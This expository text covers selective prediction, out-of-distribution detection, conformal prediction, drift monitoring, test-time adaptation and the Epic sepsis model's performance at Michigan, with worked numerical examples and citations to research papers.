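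Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it instead declines the 200 cases in which it is least confident, and 70 of the errors are among them, it makes 30 errors in 800 answers. The error rate falls from 10% to 3.75% at a coverage of 80%. A person now has to handle the 200 declined cases, including 130 that the model would have got right.

For a fixed number of declined cases, only the order of the confidences matters. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 cases would contain about 20 errors and the error rate would stay at 10%. An overconfident model can still abstain well if its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones.

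Choosing the threshold by cost requires calibrated confidence. If an error costs $100 and human review costs $10, the system should decline a case whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. In the example, declining 200 cases lowers the total cost from $10,000 to $5,000, provided the reviewers make no mistakes.

### Who gets declined

The average can hide a very uneven result. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from two groups of patients, and most of the 200 declined cases come from the smaller group.

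| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 |
| Errors without abstention | 40 (5%) | 60 (30%) |
| Declined cases | 60 | 140 |
| Errors removed | 25 | 45 |
| Errors among answered cases | 15 of 740 (2%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Seven in ten patients in the smaller group now wait for a human reviewer, and the model is still wrong for a quarter of those it answers. The smaller group's error rate was six times that of the larger group and is now twelve times. This group may gain most from abstention if the reviewers are quick and accurate, but it suffers most of the harm if a declined case means a month's delay.

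Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern on five datasets with known shortcuts, including Waterbirds and CelebA. On MultiNLI, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined more cases.

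A model that relies on a shortcut makes confident errors, which a confidence threshold does not remove. Jones and colleagues analysed this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on 84% of that group, and if it declines every case with a margin between −1 and 1, its accuracy on the rest is 96%. In a group with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation, the same rule lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the confident answers are wrong.

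One of their datasets contains chest X-rays, which the model uses to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. Models trained with group DRO, which had similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, improved in every group when they abstained.

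### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" cannot label a fox correctly, so it should abstain. Detectors of such out-of-distribution inputs score each input's familiarity and reject those below a threshold.

The standard baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, uses the highest probability the classifier gives to any category. Distance scores instead use the classifier's features, the numbers its last layer receives. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the nearest category, relative to the usual spread in each direction. A departure of 5 is large for a feature that normally varies by 1 but unremarkable for one that normally varies by 10.

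Density scores come from a generative model, which learns p(x), how likely each input is under the training distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that rejecting inputs with a low p(x) can fail completely, although it seems the most principled approach and had been recommended since the 1990s. The team trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. Glow needed 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. Two other types of generative model produced the same result, but a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

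When inputs have many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from any typical sample. A bell curve over 3,072 colour values is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 standard deviations away. A flat grey image at the centre would get a higher density than any typical sample. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the house-number result partly to a similar cause. The house-number images vary less than the photographs, so they fall where the model's density is high.

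### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores will not solve the problem, because neither confidence scores nor distance scores establish whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels fits, and distance scores measure whether the features are unusual.

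A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image and fail to flag an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about which label applies, even though the images are familiar. Training also doesn't require a classifier to learn features beyond those that distinguish its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score ranked a familiar image above a dog only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

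They also tested the usual repairs:

- Training the model to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection on most tests of new categories, but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of familiar things.
- An extra "anything else" category worked only for things resembling its examples. A network that had seen cups and skyscrapers in that category recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
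- Methods based on disagreement between plausible models, such as ensembles, can get worse with more training data. The models come to agree, while unfamiliar inputs remain as common as before.
- A much larger model, pretrained on web images, still had features that could not fully separate ImageNet from similar unfamiliar images.

The same criticism applies to generative models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an input is foreign depends on how common it is among foreign inputs relative to familiar ones, and p(x) measures only how common it is among familiar ones. If familiar values centre on 0 and foreign ones on 2, with the same spread, the best detector flags high values, but a detector based on a perfect model of the familiar data flags −2 as readily as 2.

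One reply to the critique is that users care about errors, not where an input came from. This makes some of the critique's evidence look less damaging. For example, a language model trained on MultiNLI accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI, but the two datasets have the same task and three labels. Many of those confident answers may therefore be correct, and rejecting them would waste them. The reply fails when a classifier with no dog category is shown dogs, because every answer it gives is wrong.

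Predicting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs need separate tests. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for scoring a whole system on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a deployed system receives both. For noisy scans or data from a new hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that still performs well to one that flags the input as unfamiliar.

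### What a detector can learn

Detection has limits that no choice of score can remove, because the developer has no examples of what to detect. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input when these may overlap with familiar ones. They also proved that learning is impossible in some cases without overlap. Ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection across all cases without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for the result to help.

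Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more encouraging results under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. But it can need an enormous number of examples, since ten measurements divided into ten steps each give ten billion cells to fill. Without a gap like τ, it is not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because unfamiliar ones could lie arbitrarily close to the training examples.

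### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method makes no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, and has 99 labeled cases that the model did not train on.

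1. For each of these calibration cases, compute a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. The general rule in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted rate of misses. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
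3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than this cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a picture a 60% probability of being a cat, 25% a dog, 10% a fox and 5% a wolf, the set is {cat, dog}. The system can then send a person any case whose set has more than one answer.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls in the first 90 with probability 90/100. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are larger.

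In this literature, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases answered. The 90% is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can vary much more between kinds of case. If four-fifths of patients are easy to diagnose and have 97.5% coverage, coverage for the rest could be 60%, and the average would still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee useful sets with the chosen coverage for each individual input when the inputs are continuous and their distribution is unknown.

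The guarantee doesn't directly limit selective risk either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets miss the right answer. If 500 sets contain a single answer and the other 500 contain several, always including the right one, then all 100 misses are among the single-answer sets. A system that gives those single answers and abstains on the rest has an error rate of 20% on the cases it answers.

### Conformal prediction under shift

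Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose the transcription service returns a set of possible transcripts for each request, and calibrates these sets when 90% of requests come from quiet rooms and 10% from cars. Coverage is 95% in quiet rooms and 45% in cars, which averages to 90%. If half of the requests later come from cars, coverage falls to 70%, even though the model and the cutoff have not changed.

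If the shift is a covariate shift, importance weighting can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) applies the usual weights to the calibration scores. In this example, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for quiet rooms and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for cars. The cutoff is the score at or below which the calibration cases make up 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new case, which is treated as having the worst possible score. If the new case makes up more than 10% of the total, the set includes every possible answer, which amounts to abstaining.

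If 89 of the 99 calibration requests come from quiet rooms and 10 from cars, weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 36. Coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. The usual conditions for importance weighting also apply, including overlap between calibration and deployment inputs, which *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally.

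The restored 90% is again an average over calibration sets, and it is harder to guarantee coverage for the particular set a developer has. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for a small group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. A bound based only on the largest weight treats the calibration set as 21 times smaller. By the effective-sample-size rule, the set shrinks by only about a sixth, so much of the apparent loss comes from a crude proof.

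Adaptive conformal inference, from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), requires no weights but must learn the right answer after each prediction. *When World Models Lie* (2026) writes the update as

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where α is the target rate of misses, α_t is the rate used to set the cutoff at step t, and err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and λ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine successes.

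The long-run guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. When α_t falls to zero or below, the set includes every answer and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. When α_t reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and must miss, so α_t falls. α_t therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up all the updates shows that with these settings the number of misses never differs from 10% of the predictions by more than 91. After 10,000 predictions, the miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9%. After 500, the guarantee ensures only that the miss rate is no higher than 28.2%.

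An average over time is also a weak guarantee. A system that listed every possible answer nine times out of ten, and nothing the tenth time, would have exactly 90% coverage. The adaptive method can miss repeatedly just after a shift and compensate later with sets that are too large. A larger λ makes it react faster but makes the size of its sets vary more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and, unlike the earlier analysis, does not assume that the size of the shift is known.

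### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Learning theorists have also asked when a learner could avoid all errors by declining to answer. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "yes" or "no". A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" meets this definition, so they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that, with high probability, its program answers "I don't know" on at most a small share ε of inputs.

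The learner keeps every rule that fits the examples so far and answers only when all of them agree. Suppose a bank approves loans above some fixed income, and the examples include a refusal at $40,000 and an approval at $42,000. The learner answers "no" up to $40,000, "yes" from $42,000, and "I don't know" in between. The true rule is always among those it keeps, so every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct, even for inputs from a completely different population, though distribution shift can make it answer "I don't know" more often.

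This protection depends on the true rule being in a known list and on every label being correct. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 proof that learning even rectangles this way can take an exponential number of examples. Rivest and Sloan avoided this difficulty for complicated rules by having a teacher divide the rule into simple parts and teach them one at a time. In a related approach, a person supplies the answer whenever the learner's candidate rules disagree. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* says such guarantees are hard to prove beyond small lists of rules and linear predictors.

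Goldwasser and colleagues allowed a small rate of errors and no longer assumed that inputs in use resemble those in training. In their model, called PQ learning, the learner gets labeled examples from a distribution P and unlabeled inputs from any other distribution Q. It may decline to answer at most a share ε of inputs from P and may wrongly answer at most a share ε of inputs from Q. The same true rule must label inputs from both distributions.

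The learner needs the unlabeled inputs to decide what to decline. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it a million times, and a filter that chose in advance what to decline will misclassify every copy. A learner that sees the new inputs can detect the cluster of copies. The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier and then looks for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It declines the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier remains. In an experiment with handwritten letters, a version trained on lower-case letters declined mostly capitals when given a mixture of both.

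The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs from Q, not just the answered ones. If ε is 1% and the learner answers only 2% of the new inputs, half of its answers could be wrong. If P and Q barely overlap, the learner may have to decline nearly everything. Learning is also slower, since for a class of rules with complexity d and n examples, the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n) instead of d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the error is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

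### Testing for shift before trusting a model

A developer could instead accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires a learner that accepts a batch to have low error on the distribution the batch came from. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the input distribution has not shifted, so it cannot simply reject every batch.

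Their main method checks whether each input variable has the expected mean in the new data, then checks the means of squares, of products of two variables, and so on up to products of k. If all of these match, any rule that low-degree polynomials approximate closely enough will do about as well on the new inputs. With 100 variables and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million means to check. For some classes of rules, any such test takes far longer than ordinary learning. The test also uses no labels from the new data, so it can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

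The first algorithms could reject a batch over a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) introduced tests that must accept small differences. Surbhi Goel, who worked on these algorithms, was an invited speaker at the 2025 workshop on unreliable data, according to NeurIPS.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for deciding whether to reject a whole batch can be turned into an efficient method for deciding which individual inputs to decline, although the second task seems much harder. The result requires no assumptions about the training distribution. A test rejects a batch because of some difference between the old and new data, and single inputs must contain a little of that difference. The algorithm combines many of these small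 differences to divide the inputs into regions. It declines inputs in regions that consist almost entirely of new data and uses the learner's answers where the test accepts.

The equivalence also means that if one task is hard, so is the other. Even for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff, both tasks are at least as hard as a learning problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. Assumptions about the training data can avoid this difficulty. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial for several classes of rules when the training inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a bell curve. These results cover much simpler rules than those a large neural network learns.

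A learner also benefits from choosing inputs and requesting their labels before it sees the new data. Halfspaces then become efficiently learnable with no assumptions about either distribution. A bank that can ask an expert about well-chosen hypothetical applicants may therefore learn more about when to abstain than one that only collects more records of past applicants.

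## Monitoring and adapting a system after deployment

Once a system is in use, the people who run it have to determine whether the data has changed, whether the change matters, how accurate the model is now, and how to respond. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. New blood pressure monitors may change a hospital's data without making its predictions worse. A new infection can make the predictions much worse before any input looks unusual.

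### Testing for a change in the data

A two-sample test compares a recent sample with a reference sample, usually from training. It calculates how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance if both samples came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. It compares the share of each sample that falls below a given value, and finds the value where the two shares differ most. If 40% of the reference patients are under 50 and 55% of this week's patients are, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points. To test many features together, developers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as they do to estimate importance weights. If it does better than guessing on cases it wasn't trained on, the data have probably changed.

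If a hospital tests 50 features for changes every day at the 5% level, it will get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.1%, which reduces false alarms to about one day in 20. It also makes the tests miss more small changes. With 200 patients a day and a very large reference sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds 9.6 percentage points. At the 0.1% level, the gap must exceed 13.8 points.

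With a million recent records instead of 200, a gap of 0.2 points is enough to trigger an alarm even at the 0.1% level. The change is real, but one that small will seldom affect the model's accuracy.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from census records that did not change. One detector, the population stability index, is popular in credit scoring. It sorts values into ten bins and measures how much each bin's share has changed. At its usual threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on almost none with 300 or more. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised hardly any false alarms but also missed nearly every change that Singh made to people's ages. Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with reducing false alarms, but the paper's counts are the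 same with and without it, possibly because the monitoring software already corrects by default.

Alarms can also be unrelated to harm. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a monitor of 22 features gave sporadic alerts before any drift began, then gave no reliable signal while the classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, so *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a separate test for it that compares prediction errors and therefore needs the true outcomes.

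### Tests that allow continuous checking

The Bonferroni correction for 50 features doesn't account for testing them every day. A false alarm on one day in 20 still means false alarms on about 18 days a year. Sequential tests instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check the results.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain one kind of sequential test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A simple version works like this:

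1. Score each new case by how badly its true outcome fits the model's prediction.
2. Let p be the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. With ties broken at random, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.
3. Start with a wealth of 1, and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each case. Surprising cases have a low p and increase the wealth. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit.
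4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching c to at most 1/c if nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off at c = 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system. Real changes can still trigger an alarm quickly. If a new infection appears and every case has a p of 0.1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4 with each case and passes 20 on the ninth.

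An ordinary betting test also raises alarms about harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues reduce these alarms by applying importance weights to the scores. They also run a second test on the inputs alone to help diagnose the cause. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age.

| Change | Test on inputs | Weighted test on outcomes | Diagnosis |
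|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, whom the training data cover well | detects a change | no alarm | mild covariate shift |
| Patients much older than those in training | detects a change | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for weighting |
| A new microbe that is severe in children | no change | alarm | concept shift |

Other sequential tests measure harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's risk too far above its normal level. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2021 method that computes a lower bound on the average error since launch and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error plus a tolerance. An average since launch can respond slowly. If the error rate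 rose from 8% to 40% after 1,000 cases, the average would take another 280 cases to reach 15%.

ICML (2026) lists both research groups among the contributors to its Hypothesis Testing Workshop on 11 July. It says the workshop's topics included tests that stay valid under continuous checking and the detection of shifts in patient subgroups.

These guarantees can fail badly when their assumptions are false. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and make a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprising value can count as evidence up to 96 times. In a simulation with no harmful change, a test that should have raised at most 3 false alarms in 60 runs raised 2 or 3 when forecasts shared no outcomes, and 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped.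 Testing only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the model was not learning. A hospital model that updates each patient's risk several times an hour has the same kind of overlap.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most direct way to measure accuracy, but the outcomes may arrive late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a system handles 300 cases a day and the drift advances one step every 500 cases. At that rate, the data drift about four steps if outcomes take a week to arrive and 219 steps if they take a year.

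Several methods therefore estimate accuracy from unlabeled inputs. The simplest averages the model's confidence, which is accurate if the model is still calibrated. Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a better one in 2022, which uses a confidence threshold. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.7. If only 820 of the next 1,000 unlabeled cases are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the share the model gets right.

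Agreement between models, which can be measured without labels, gives another estimate of accuracy after a shift. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that when models' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of neural networks fall on nearly the same line. If pairs that agree on 80% of old inputs agree on 66% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of old inputs agree on 80% of new ones, then a model with 85% accuracy before the shift should have about 73% after it. The method is unreliable for shifts where accuracies don't follow a line, and two models that have learned the same shortcut may agree on wrong answers.

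A more cautious approach is to estimate the model's error in the worst plausible case. Elan Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. If the model's error on old data is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 14% of new ones, the estimated upper limit on the new error is 5% + (14% − 2%) = 17%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This method assumes that the model's error increases no more from old inputs to new ones than its disagreement with the critic does.

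Where old and new inputs overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the model on similar cases, which can make it too pessimistic. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and reduce the reward for disagreement on new inputs that look like old ones. They also assume that, where the two overlap, the model makes no more errors on new data than on old. The table shows the results on a range of benchmarks, excluding models trained to make the old and new data look alike.

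| Method | Average error of the estimate | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Original critic | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Overlap-aware critic | 11.9 points | 93% |

The confidence threshold came closest on average, but it overstated accuracy in 71% of cases. A hospital deciding whether a model is still safe to use would probably prefer the overlap-aware critic, whose estimates are less precise but seldom too high. The critic did worse on models trained to make old and new data look alike, overstating accuracy in 27% of cases. Such training can erase differences that matter, which makes the overlap look larger than it is.

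No method that estimates accuracy from unlabeled inputs alone can work for every shift, because the same inputs are compatible with different accuracies. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with 95% accuracy. If the inputs stay the same but the rule that determines the correct answers reverses, its accuracy falls to 5%. The method gives the same estimate whether or not the rule reverses, so it must be wrong by at least 45 percentage points in one of the two cases. Mishra and Liu rule out a reversal by assuming that the labeling rule stays the same, since checking this would require labels from the new data.

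A few hundred labels can therefore be more useful than a better estimator. If staff check 600 recent cases chosen at random and find that the model got 6% wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 11%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Decker, Thon and Liao combine label-free estimation with labeling for gradual shifts. Their method estimates accuracy, tracks how uncertain the estimate is, and requests a limited number of labels to make it reliable again.

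### Adapting to unlabeled data

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with only the new inputs to learn from. The standard algorithm is Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adjusts the model to reduce the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

Here p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. With two classes, a prediction of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. For each new batch of inputs, Tent does the following:

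1. It recomputes the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalize its internal signals, so that they fit the new batch.
2. It calculates the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It makes a small change to the numbers that scale and shift those signals, in the direction that lowers the entropy. The rest of the network stays fixed.

This can work well when a shift lowers the model's confidence without changing its top prediction, as mild blur often does. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent reduced the error rate to 44%, about six percentage points below that of the best earlier method.

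Tent cannot check whether the model's favoured answer is right. If the model gives a picture of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat, Tent raises that probability. The model is then more likely to label the next dog a cat, and the error reinforces itself. A model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by labelling every picture a cat with 100% confidence. Schirmer and colleagues produced this collapse by running Tent with very large steps on slightly noisy images. After a few batches, the network gave every image the same label.

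A fall in entropy is therefore a poor indicator of whether adaptation is working. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs of a related method that differed only in random seed ended with almost the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) applied entropy minimization to an agent that carries out tasks on websites. On one benchmark, the unadapted agent completed 61 tasks, while the adapted versions completed 23, 36 and 34 and increasingly stopped after a single step. On a second benchmark, entropy fell just as far, but the success rate stayed about the same.

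The usual safeguard is to skip inputs whose predictions have high entropy, so that the model learns only from its more confident answers. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also favors parameter settings where small changes barely affect the entropy. Skipping uncertain inputs still leaves confident mistakes, and *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) points out that it wastes data in medical imaging, where data are often scarce.

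Schirmer and colleagues also built a label-free monitor for models that are being adapted. It uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors, and resets the threshold for "uncertain" after every update, because Tent makes a model more confident whether or not it is right. The monitor detected the collapse and raised no alarm on unshifted images. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, which nobody can check without labels. The monitor also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

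Evidence on whether adaptation helps is mixed. *Test-Time Adaptation for Event Prediction via Lightweight Adapters* (Grover, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2026), from the ICLR 2026 drift workshop, reported error reductions of up to 20.3% on five real datasets with event-prediction models. In forecasting, Han and colleagues tested an adapter that could learn from true outcomes as they arrived. Under realistic delays, the adapted model did worse than the unchanged one in 29 of 30 comparisons.

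Developers can make this comparison themselves by keeping an unchanged copy of the model running, which also helps with monitoring. Han and colleagues found that the adapter adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps. After that, its errors no longer revealed the change, while the unchanged model's errors stayed high.

### Retraining, reverting or abstaining

Adaptation is one of several possible responses to a shift, and the best choice depends on the cause.

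| Response | What it needs | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt without labels | new inputs | mild covariate shift | reinforcing errors |
| Retrain | labeled cases from the new conditions | lasting changes, including concept shift | delay, or learning from faulty records |
| Revert to an earlier version | a version that still works | a faulty update | no benefit if the world has changed |
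| Abstain | people who can take over | an unknown cause, or no safe model | extra work and slower decisions |

If a data feed has broken, repairing it is better than any of these. Retraining could make matters worse, because the model would learn to depend on the faulty values.

A model retrained too soon after a change has few examples of the new conditions to learn from, but waiting keeps a poor model in use. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) introduced a test of whether enough data to retrain have arrived since the change. On data from four fields, retraining when the test indicated did at least as well as retraining after the best fixed waiting period. This is useful because nobody knows the best fixed period in advance.

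*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the ICLR drift workshop, automates the choice between responses. The system combines changes in the inputs, the model's uncertainty and its calibration into probabilities for four explanations: no drift, covariate shift, concept shift or a shift in one subgroup. It also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error. While the bound is below a set limit, the system may recalibrate or adapt the model. If the bound rises above the limit, the system passes cases to people and moves on to reverting or retraining the model, with a minimum waiting time between these larger steps.

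The system had almost no periods of unsafe operation in tests that included the tumour slides from Camelyon17, and it outperformed both constant adaptation and scheduled retraining. Its safety depends on the random labels, because the probabilities for the four explanations come from artificial shifts and could be wrong for a real shift. The labels also have to arrive soon, because if they take a month, the bound describes the model's error a month ago.

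### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

Sepsis can kill within days, and early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want to identify patients before they become very ill. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from a patient's records every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient visits in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

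Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis. It therefore missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays it flagged were false alarms. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of the flagged sepsis cases, so staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

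A common measure of such a model's performance is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

Some of that difference may not have come from distribution shift. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) evaluated the model again at Michigan and got an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Scores late in a stay can reflect tests or drugs that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis. A drift monitor would not have found this problem, because from the day the model was switched on, its score partly reflected what doctors already knew.

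A real shift followed in spring 2020, when hospitals postponed planned operations and Covid-19 patients arrived with fevers and fast breathing, which had been signs of bacterial sepsis in the training data. A second study by Wong and colleagues covered 24 hospitals in the weeks around their first Covid-19 cases. The number of daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched the alerts off. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) attribute the decision to spurious alerts and say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis.

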